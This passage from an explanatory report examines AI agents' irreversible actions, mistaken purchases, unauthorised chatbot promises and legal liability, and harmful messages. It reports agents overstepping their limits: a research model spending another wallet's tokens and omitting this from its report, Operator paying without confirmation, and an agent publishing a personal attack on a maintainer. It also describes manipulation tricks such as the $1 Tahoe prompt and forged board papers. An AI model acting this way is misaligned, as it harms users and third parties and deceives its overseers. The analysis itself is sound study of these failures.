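The deleted file shows that an act can be serious without being consequential in this sense. The file belongs only to the user, and the harness can often prevent the loss by saving a copy first. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a confirmed copy can move a change to a private file into the restorable class, but if the copy fails, the change returns to its original class. A saved file can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure. Probably the most practical difference is that good engineering can make private changes reversible, while whether a payment or message can be undone depends on what other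 people know and agree to.

A calendar invitation is harder to classify. The agent can delete the entry and restore everyone's calendar, but an invitation whose title reveals planned redundancies does harm as soon as people read it. Waghmare and Sufi classify an act with incidental notifications by whether the agent can reverse the underlying change, and they classify deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible. An invitation is arguably both, and they admit that the boundary needs clearer guidance. Under the definition used here, it counts as consequential because the agent can't withdraw a notice that people have read. Most invitations are harmless, though, and users would find it tiresome to confirm each one.

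Shared documents and code repositories belong to other people as well as the user. Version control keeps the old text, but undoing an agent's edit can still affect someone else's work. In one Waghmare and Sufi test, another contributor saved work to a Git repository after the agent did. The usual undo command then removed the contributor's entry from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. Public repositories carry a worse risk, because an agent that publishes a password and then reverts the change leaves the password in the history for anyone to find. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) addresses some of these problems by grading a proposed code change as reversible, a merged change as semi-reversible, and publication to outsiders as hard to reverse.

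### Would one question be enough?

A harness that checked only an action's reach would miss the deleted photograph. It would also stop too often, and Waghmare and Sufi give a rough measure of how often. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning it deals with outside systems. They translated these labels into their own classes with a cautious rule that counted any open-world tool as irreversible unless it was read-only. The rule put 154 tools in that class, but their own registry listed only 73 of them there, and it listed 22 of the others as having no effect. The registry's entries are drafts, and some makers leave labels blank, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but a rule this blunt clearly overstates the risk of many tools.

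Asking only whether the user can undo an action has a different problem, which is that it overlooks harm to other people. Suppose a user can't decide where to eat, so the agent reserves tables at five restaurants and cancels four of them an hour before dinner. The user pays nothing for the cancellations, but four restaurants have empty tables they could have filled.

The answers to the two questions also determine who can give permission. A user who doesn't care about an old file can let the agent delete it, and no one else has to agree. But the user can't accept a loss on behalf of the restaurants or the people on a mailing list.

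People who supervise coding agents seem to weigh both already. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and drew firmer boundaries around destructive acts and sensitive data. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools make it clearer which acts the user can reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that does this by marking the effects it can't compensate for, so that users don't assume the undo button will reverse them.

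Neither question measures the size of the harm. A non-refundable $3 e-book and a non-refundable $3,000 flight get the same two answers, so a harness needs a spending limit or something similar to tell them apart.

Sorting tools into classes is also harder than the table may suggest. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry with AI help and rated 148 tools, only 75 ratings matched the existing labels, and 67 were higher. Part of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see the result.

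### How often agents do things they can't undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from businesses and developers using Claude through its public API. Claude read each call with the surrounding conversation and judged 0.8% of the acts, about 8,000, to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. Claude also judged that 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval.

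The 0.8% is a share of calls, not tasks. If an agent uses 124 calls to search for flights, compare them and fill in forms, then one call to pay, its rate is 0.8%, even though every trip it books ends in a purchase. Long programming tasks, with many repeated file edits, lower the average further. Anthropic acknowledges that its sampling overrepresents such work, and software engineering made up nearly half of the calls.

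A much higher proportion of available tools can do something irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi class 115 of the 536 tools in their registry, or 21.5%, as irreversible. They class each tool by the broadest effect it can have, so a database tool counts as irreversible even if an agent mostly uses it for small corrections. The two figures are compatible because agents can have many dangerous tools and seldom use them.

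Anthropic also had to analyse each call in isolation, and couldn't see whether a person later reviewed the act in a customer's own system. It couldn't tell real acts from tests either, so some irreversible ones may have been simulations. The groups of calls with the most autonomy included agents that sent meeting reminders and agents that traded cryptocurrency, though Anthropic couldn't confirm that the trades went through. The data comes from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before OpenAI put dots and ChatGPT Wallet on sale. An agent whose main job is shopping or answering email would presumably have a much higher rate.

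## What has gone wrong when agents bought things or opened accounts?

Anthropic's 0.8% figure counts irreversible acts whether or not anyone regretted them. Most of the evidence about acts people regretted comes from individual cases, some well documented and others known only from one person's account.

### A dollhouse and four pounds of cookies

Some of the earliest complaints involved voice assistants. In January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old in Texas had asked her family's Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, to play dollhouse with her and get her a dollhouse. A $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies then arrived, according to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017). When a San Diego television anchor covering the story said "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" on air, viewers complained that their own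 speakers had tried to order one.

Alexa almost certainly did not order hundreds of dollhouses after the broadcast, although Fortune (2017) wrote of erroneous purchases and by February a reader was asking the fact-checking site Snopes whether the story was true. Amazon told Snopes that a customer must ask Alexa to order a product and then answer "yes" when it asks for confirmation. Snopes tested two devices, could not place an order without that second step, and found no viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse. A source told Adweek the same thing. If the broadcast activated some speakers, the confirmation step seems to have prevented orders.

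The Texas order is harder to explain. Voice purchasing was on by default, but the family hadn't asked for a dollhouse, and the mother's log of the conversation appears to show Alexa replying that it couldn't find an answer. If Amazon's description is right, someone must have said "yes". Amazon didn't mention any check on whose voice it was, though customers could turn off voice purchasing or require a code. Amazon also offered free returns on physical goods ordered by voice, so the family could have sent the dollhouse back.

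### Eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver, as he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to the delivery service Instacart. A few minutes later, Fowler's credit card app showed a purchase.

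Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. The tip, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43, although Operator reported $19.68. It did decline an Instacart membership.

OpenAI's launch announcement, which Futurism quoted, said that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. Operator did not ask Fowler. Nothing else stopped the payment, because he had logged in to the grocery services so that Operator could search them, and the logins gave it access to the saved credit cards.

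OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests there had been other cases, though OpenAI gave no number. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user. Fowler's remark about adding eggs may have created such a situation. It allowed Operator to fill a basket, but Operator may have treated it as permission to buy. This is one customer's account, but the card charge, the delivered eggs and OpenAI's admission support it.

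### Claude runs a shop

Fowler hadn't given Operator permission to buy anything, but Anthropic deliberately let its model make purchases in an experiment that began in spring 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, named Claudius for the experiment, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit on products bought from wholesalers and to keep its balance from falling below zero. It could search the web, set prices, email suppliers and chat with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

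One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then made similar requests. Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also gave away goods, including a cube, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

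Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling Claudius and handled its orders. Their role was to supply the goods, not to guard against bad purchases, and a human wholesaler wouldn't normally refuse an order because the buyer planned to resell at a loss.

By the end of 2025 the shop was doing much better, and weeks with a loss had mostly disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Anthropic had changed several things:

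- Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- The inventory system now always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item.
- New instructions made Claudius research prices and delivery times before it quoted them.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive.

Anthropic thinks the procedures were among the most useful changes and that the chief executive may have been a hindrance. Cash cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved roughly eight requests for leniency towards customers for each one it refused. Customers had also grown tired of haggling, and so much changed at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better models. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself. Anthropic withheld a payment tool to ensure that a person checked every purchase first, so the better results don't show how the shop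 would have done without that check.

Claudius could still make commitments. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, and as with the onion contract, a colleague happened to notice the problem.

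The Wall Street Journal tested the shop in its newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern described the results in the Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. Nearly 70 journalists tried to persuade Claudius to give away its stock. One sent it more than 140 messages, and another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging. It approved a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The Journal later returned the PlayStation.

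People first had to approve Claudius's orders, and later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so either a person approved the order or the limit didn't apply to it. The newer version, with Cash in charge, kept charging for items for a while. Then a reporter presented forged board papers suspending Cash's authority, Cash accepted them, and everything was free again.

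Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that long conversations had crowded out Claudius's original instructions. Anthropic also said this model had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude it sells. The customers were trying hard to break the system, so the losses are weak evidence of how an agent would perform in an ordinary shop. They do show that an agent with permission to spend is unreliable if it can't recognise who can change that permission.

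Andon Labs has since expanded to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, who co-founded and runs the company, said humans probably couldn't do much better than the agent running the office vending machine. He gave no profit figures. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried another of the company's agents, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for the attendees. It rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, which was better than Cash had done. But it lost track of several orders among dozens of requests, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time.

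### Purchases and sign-ups in 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 involved tokens with almost no value. On 26 June, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network that charges a fee in test tokens to run code. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) explains that the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend anything. When it failed to get free tokens, it wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (sets of words that work like a password) were public. One wallet held enough tokens, so the model used it.

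OpenAI's logs show that the model considered whether it had permission. It concluded that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September, 91 days later, while auditing old runs.

OpenAI still classed the spending as unauthorised use, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*. The company concluded that a model may decide an act is harmless and go ahead without the owner's permission. The person who set the task couldn't have given permission, because the wallet belonged to someone else. A spending limit in dollars would probably not have helped, since the tokens had no price. OpenAI has since blocked internet access in similar tests and extended its monitoring to all model activity, so that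 security staff are alerted immediately if a model goes online without permission.

The research model's failure to report its spending matters as much as the spending itself. Someone who relied on its summary would have had no reason to look for a payment. Operator got the price of the eggs wrong, but it reported that it had bought them.

In September, Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on a computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for unwanted services from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business (Smith, 2026, *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*). Posta wasn't sure what else the agent had touched. It isn't clear whether the agent had instructions to ask first.

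Posta's account is the only source for this incident, and Solo.io has an interest in telling the story. It had just released agentdesktop, a free tool that lets companies see and restrict what agents do on employees' laptops, and it presented the incident as one reason for building the tool. Agentdesktop can limit an agent to approved websites. That would prevent a sign-up with an unfamiliar service, but AWS would probably already be approved for a developer who uses it at work.

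The evidence for the swimsuit case is weaker still. A woman who had returned a swimsuit wanted an agent to look for a replacement. It ordered one with money from the refund and skipped the usual confirmation step, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026). The Ukrainian site took the story from another outlet and doesn't name the agent or explain how it skipped the confirmation. If the account is accurate, the refund matters because someone who watches their credit card closely may be less attentive to a credit balance.

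On 21 October, KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others had told consumers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping agents, and had said that customers may have to pay when an agent they authorised misunderstands them. These statements were milder than the title of TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*. KSL didn't describe any customer who had lost money. The warnings are evidence that banks expect disputes, but much weaker evidence that agents are already misusing many accounts.

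In November, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that his AI agent had ordered, though they weren't on the shopping list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reproduces parts of the conversation that Smith posted online. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the list, but the list had no such line. It couldn't explain why it had chosen four cartons of 18.

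The agent said it put the eggs "in the cart you checked out". If that is right, Smith personally made the final purchase, so the safeguard that Operator skipped was in place but failed because Smith didn't notice one wrong line in a basket of groceries. This too is one person's story, although there are screenshots.

### Sorting the failures by cause

An agent may take the wrong action because it misreads the request, gets a detail wrong, or infers a permission that nobody gave. A missing confirmation can accompany any of these causes because it explains only why nobody stopped the action.

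| Case | Why the agent acted | Confirmation | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas dollhouse | Misread request | Required, according to Amazon, but apparently from any voice | Family's account; details in dispute |
| Operator's eggs | Inferred permission, plus a wrong total | Missing | Customer's account; OpenAI admitted the error |
| Test wallet | Inferred permission | None | OpenAI's own logs |
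| AWS sign-up | Inferred permission | Unknown | One person's account, through a company with a related product |
| Swimsuit | Inferred permission | Reportedly skipped | One person's account, second-hand |
| 72 eggs | Wrong detail | The user apparently checked out | One person's account, with screenshots |

It can be hard to tell whether an agent misread a request or inferred permission. Operator may have misunderstood "find", or it may have understood the word and assumed that Fowler would want the eggs. The test wallet case is clearer, because the model understood the task, recognised that permission was in question, and found a justification for going ahead. Better reading comprehension would not have prevented that. Asking the same model to decide when to pause might not have either, and a block in the harness would have been more dependable.

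Wrong details need a different remedy, because a confirmation step shows the eggs on the screen but the user still has to spot them. Software could compare the basket with the shopping list and highlight anything extra, which would be easier to check than 40 lines of groceries.

Project Vend doesn't fit the scheme well. Claudius had permission to buy tungsten cubes and got what it ordered, but it was bad at business. A confirmation step would help only if the person approving the order knew what the cubes would sell for. The forged board papers are closer to inferred permission, though someone had deliberately created the false impression.

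### Why the cases don't give a rate

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has an entry for Fowler's eggs based on a single newspaper column. It also lists the Wall Street Journal's test, in which dozens of people tried to make the agent fail. Counting both as purchasing incidents would group an ordinary customer's bad surprise with a stress test.

OpenAI's public tracker of misbehaviour by its models listed 19 incidents by mid-October 2026, according to Grigera Naón. These included unauthorised access to data and changes to business systems as well as spending. The tracker covers only incidents that OpenAI has found and chosen to publish, and the wallet incident was missing for three months because nobody knew about it.

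Neither collection records how many purchases went well, so we can't use them to work out how often purchases go wrong. One unwanted carton of eggs would be a very good record if Operator's users made 10,000 purchases in February 2025, but a poor one if they made 50.

The cases that reach the public aren't typical either. Fowler writes about technology for a living, Posta works for a company that sells software for controlling agents, and 72 eggs are more newsworthy than a phone case in the wrong colour. Many users with a small unwanted charge will never notice it, or will get a refund and tell nobody. Public accounts can also overstate the problem, as they did with the 2017 dollhouses, when a few complaints turned into hundreds of imaginary orders.

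The number of attempts in Visa's test of 22 shopping agents is known, but the test measured whether the result suited the shopper, so an agent that chose the right television could pass even if it bought it without asking.

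## What happens when a company's chatbot promises something it should not?

When Operator bought the eggs, its own user paid for the mistake. A company's chatbot acts for the company, so its mistakes can harm a customer who never chose to use an agent. The customer usually wants the company to honour what the chatbot said, but the company often wants to disown it. The outcome depends largely on whether the chatbot stated something false, offered a deal without authority, or had already handed over the money.

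### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that the airline had reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family, and that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

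Moffatt bought tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied for the reduction within the week. Air Canada refused. After months of emails, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to update it, but the airline still wouldn't pay.

Air Canada told the tribunal, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called the argument "a remarkable submission". The most quoted part of the airline's defence is therefore Rivers's reading of it. Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

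The decision rested on negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Air Canada's best argument was that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The airline also cited its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never produced the relevant text. A company that produced its terms might do better.

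A claim of this kind compensates the customer for relying on a false statement, without turning the statement into a contract. Moffatt therefore didn't have to show that the chatbot had authority to change the airline's fares. The damages still came to roughly the promised discount, because Rivers measured the loss as the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare. He awarded C$650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The itemised fares in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so he seems to have made two C$10 errors in the airline's favour.

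The case has had more influence than its legal rank suggests. Rivers decided it as a small claim from written submissions, and the company offered very little evidence. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of lawyers, Hedley (2024) called the analysis rather superficial but expected many similar cases to follow.

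### A car for one dollar

In 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, found they could trick its chatbot into saying strange things, Gizmodo reported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 622* describes how one visitor got the chatbot to agree with any statement and told it to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. The visitor then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for no more than $1. The chatbot answered, "That's a deal," and added the line about a binding offer. A fully equipped Tahoe cost over $76,000, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The dealer did not supply the car, and it shut down the chatbot.

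The visitor would probably have lost in court. Courts generally ask how a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood an offer, and a customer who knows the seller doesn't mean it can't create a contract by accepting. This visitor had dictated the sentence that called the offer binding, and so could hardly claim to have thought it was serious.

The request is almost identical to one for a $1 car that OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should refuse. In that example, the model has the dealer's catalogue and can tell that $1 isn't a permitted deal. A chatbot without a price list would have to rely on its general knowledge of car prices, which is enough to reject $1 but not to judge a request for $2,000 off. A customer could reasonably believe that a discount of that size was real.

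A case from February 2026 is less clear-cut. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa recounts a Reddit post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to create a discount and keep raising it, until it issued a code for 80% off. The shop's order system rejected the code. The customer still paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

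Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally have to honour such promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a principal can be bound by its agent's deal if the principal led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had the power to make it. A branded chatbot on a company's official support page may well create that belief. But an hour of haggling and a rejected code should have made this customer suspicious, and Hinojosa accepts that the customer's conduct made the case easier to resolve. A shopper who got 15% off at the first request would have a much better argument.

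### False statements since Moffatt

A chatbot can also do damage by inventing a restriction. In April 2025, users of the coding assistant Cursor found that it was logging them out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customers who asked why got an email from an AI, signed "Sam", that described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. No such policy existed. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised on Reddit and said customers could use as many machines as they liked. He later blamed a security update for the logouts, according to eWeek. By then, some users had reported cancelling their subscriptions.

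Nobody wanted to hold Cursor to what its chatbot, Sam, had said. A user who cancelled over it would struggle to show a loss worth suing for, and the company lost the most. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot. A clear label might have led some of them to check what it had said before they cancelled.

German courts have since dealt with two cases about false statements. In one, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May 2026 against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) explains that the company's chatbot had told people its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles that neither doctor held. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party and, according to the law firm Härting, treated its answers as the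 company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the result to *Moffatt*.

A consumer association brought the Hamm case and asked for an order to stop the false claims, whereas Moffatt was an individual seeking money. Suits by associations matter for smaller errors, since few patients would sue over a doctor's title. The Hamm ruling isn't final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

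In the other German case, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to scams. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable because the summaries were Google's own content, not just search results (LG München I, 2026). The publishers weren't customers and Google had promised them nothing, so the case is mainly useful for how the court treated Google's warnings.

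A Chinese company won a case that seems to conflict with *Moffatt*. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and it made up a campus. When he objected, the app told him he would get 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held that an AI can't make a legally binding declaration by itself, that the promise didn't express the company's will, and that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on it. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that he hadn't shown any harm, because the false information hadn't affected his later decisions.

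The Hangzhou decision gives little help to a shop that wants to disown a discount its chatbot offered. Liang had asked a general-purpose app about a university that the app's company did not run. A shop's chatbot is more like Air Canada's, which was there to tell customers about the airline's own fares.

### Promises that companies disown

In August 2026, the China Consumers Association reported growing complaints about chatbots that made clear promises on fees, discounts or returns. Customers relied on these promises when they bought, and the businesses then said that AI answers didn't represent the company, according to *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026), a report in the Chinese legal newspaper 法治日报.

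人民日报's *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026) gives two examples. A delivery rider named Ma appealed against a 50-yuan fine, and the platform's chatbot agreed to refund it, but a staff member then told him that the chatbot's replies were only for reference. A man named Li let a second-hand marketplace's AI handle the sale of his sound card. When a buyer haggled, the AI cut the price from 1,000 yuan to 400. Li noticed after the buyer had placed the order, and he closed the order.

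Both mistakes were still fairly easy to stop, because Ma hadn't been paid and Li still had the sound card. If the chatbot had paid Ma, the platform would have had to recover the 50 yuan, perhaps from his next earnings. A shop usually can't deduct money from a customer's earnings. It would have to ask for the money back and, if the customer refused, decide whether a small refund was worth a lawsuit. It might also have a weak case, since a company that lets software issue refunds can't easily say that a particular refund wasn't its decision. It was too late to stop some of the giveaways in Project Vend, because customers had already left with the goods.

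| What the chatbot does | Example | If the company objects | Where software or staff can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States something false | Air Canada's 90-day rule | The customer may claim for losses caused by relying on it | Before the answer reaches the customer |
| Makes an unauthorised offer | The 80% discount | The customer must show that it was reasonable to believe the offer | At the checkout, or before delivery |
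| Completes a concession | A refund already in the customer's account | The company must try to get the money back | Before the payment goes out |

### What businesses do about it

The quickest response is to narrow what the chatbot will talk about. About a day after the trick became public, The Autopian tested chatbots from Fullpath, which supplied the Watsonville dealer, and found that they refused questions unrelated to cars. That restriction would stop people using a dealer's website as a free version of ChatGPT, but it wouldn't rule out the request for a $1 Tahoe, which was about a car. Fullpath now advertises a more relevant feature on its *Agentic Chat* page, which lets dealers set their own rules for how the chatbot handles questions about prices.

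A stricter version limits the chatbot to text the company has approved. This should prevent errors like the login policy that Cursor's chatbot invented, but it only works if the approved text is right. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a person may well have written the wrong answer.

Limits in the order or payment system are more dependable because they don't rely on the chatbot's judgement. The British shop's system didn't recognise the 80% code, however persuasive the customer had been. A cap on each refund works the same way, but a business also needs a cap on the total, because a chatbot that can refund £20 to anyone who asks can do so thousands of times. But caps don't help customers who get too little. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets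 Authority, gives the example of an agent that ignores a shop's extended returns policy and wrongly turns customers down.

The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA wants businesses to test their agents, have an experienced person regularly review the conversations, and correct problems quickly. Regular review can catch a repeated error, but only after the first few customers have received the wrong answer.

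China's new national standard for customer service took effect on 1 September 2026. Under it, a chatbot may explain the rules, collect documents and open a case, but a person or a set procedure should give final confirmation of anything involving prices, discounts, refunds, compensation or changes to a contract, according to 人民日报海外版's *AI客服“转人工”难？* (2026). This would have covered Ma's refund and the coupons that other customers never received. The standard is only a recommendation, though regulators and courts may refer to it when they judge a company's service.

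Human approval is also expensive. One Chinese supplier told 人民日报 that a human agent costs over 3,000 yuan a month, while its chatbot costs 10,000 yuan a year. This gives businesses a reason to let chatbots settle small claims alone. A set procedure with a low cap may be a sensible compromise.

From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses with revenue above $500 million to connect a customer to a member of staff within 15 minutes or arrange to call them back. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $5,000, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule would help a customer who doubts a chatbot's answer, but Moffatt had no reason to doubt Air Canada's. Moffatt did phone the airline on the day of the first booking, but there is no evidence that the representative said anything about claiming after the flight.

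### How far a disclaimer helps

Business Law Today advises companies to warn customers of an AI tool's limitations. Such warnings helped the defendant in Hangzhou, which had displayed them on its welcome page, in its user agreement and next to the conversation, but the court also considered the company's technical precautions and the lack of any harm. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that a court in Munich rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Air Canada lost even though it had linked to the correct rule, which went further than a general warning.

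A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is weak because it doesn't tell customers which answers to doubt. Anyone who took it seriously would have to check everything with a person, and then the company might as well not have the chatbot. Hinojosa also objects that such boilerplate would let businesses save money on staff and leave customers to pay for the errors.

A specific notice should work better. If a shop states beside the chat window that only staff can agree discounts, a customer whose chatbot conversation ends in an offer of 80% off has a clear reason not to rely on the offer. But the notice has to match what the chatbot can do. Liao Huaixue, a lawyer, told 人民日报海外版 that customers may reasonably rely on a chatbot if the company makes it the official point of contact, lets it confirm orders and gives no clear warning. A shop would have trouble relying on its notice if its checkout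 accepted discount codes that the chatbot issued.

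## What has gone wrong when agents wrote to other people or posted in public?

The British shop could reject an 80% discount code because the order still had to go through its checkout. Most messages go through no similar check. Once an agent has written an email, it needs only one more tool call to send it, and the recipient is usually the first person to read it.

Sending messages also takes the user almost no effort, but other people have to spend time reading them, including strangers who never agreed to take part. Because an email from the user's account looks like the user wrote it, a rude or mistaken one can damage a friendship or the user's standing at work.

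A message can also reveal a salary or a diagnosis, and deleting it doesn't help once someone has read it. In one of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent tried to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email client instead, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code. After a surge of poor AI-generated proposals, matplotlib began to require that each change involve a person who understands it. In February 2026, Shambaugh turned down a proposal from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

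According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the agent then published a blog post on 11 February attacking Shambaugh by name. The agent had researched his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised.

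As far as anyone can tell, no human approved the post. The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a partial copy of Shambaugh's later post about the incident, quotes the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied asking for an attack or reading the post before it went out.

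The agent had been bringing comments to its operator, who told it to stop asking. That left a personality file as the main restraint. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces the file, which contained instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private material, and everything else was "fair game". An agent that describes a rejected proposal as discrimination may well decide that a public attack doesn't break that rule.

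The operator's story is hard to check. In an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said the agent's account was active for 59 hours straight, and the attack took up only one or two of them. This makes it very unlikely that a person was controlling the agent the whole time, but someone could have stepped in for an hour. Shambaugh thinks it more likely than not that nobody did.

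Shambaugh doesn't consider the post libellous and said it didn't bother him. He was more worried about how others would interpret it, including an AI system that an employer might use to screen job applicants. Roughly a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why.

### Thank-you notes from AI Village

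The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, an experiment that gives several AI models computers, email accounts and a shared goal, and lets the public watch. On 25 December 2025 the goal was "Do random acts of kindness."

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct what one agent did next. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, chose to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and found his email address in the record of a code change. It emailed him six paragraphs of thanks for his work. Two other well-known programmers had received similar notes that morning. Pike responded with a furious public post.

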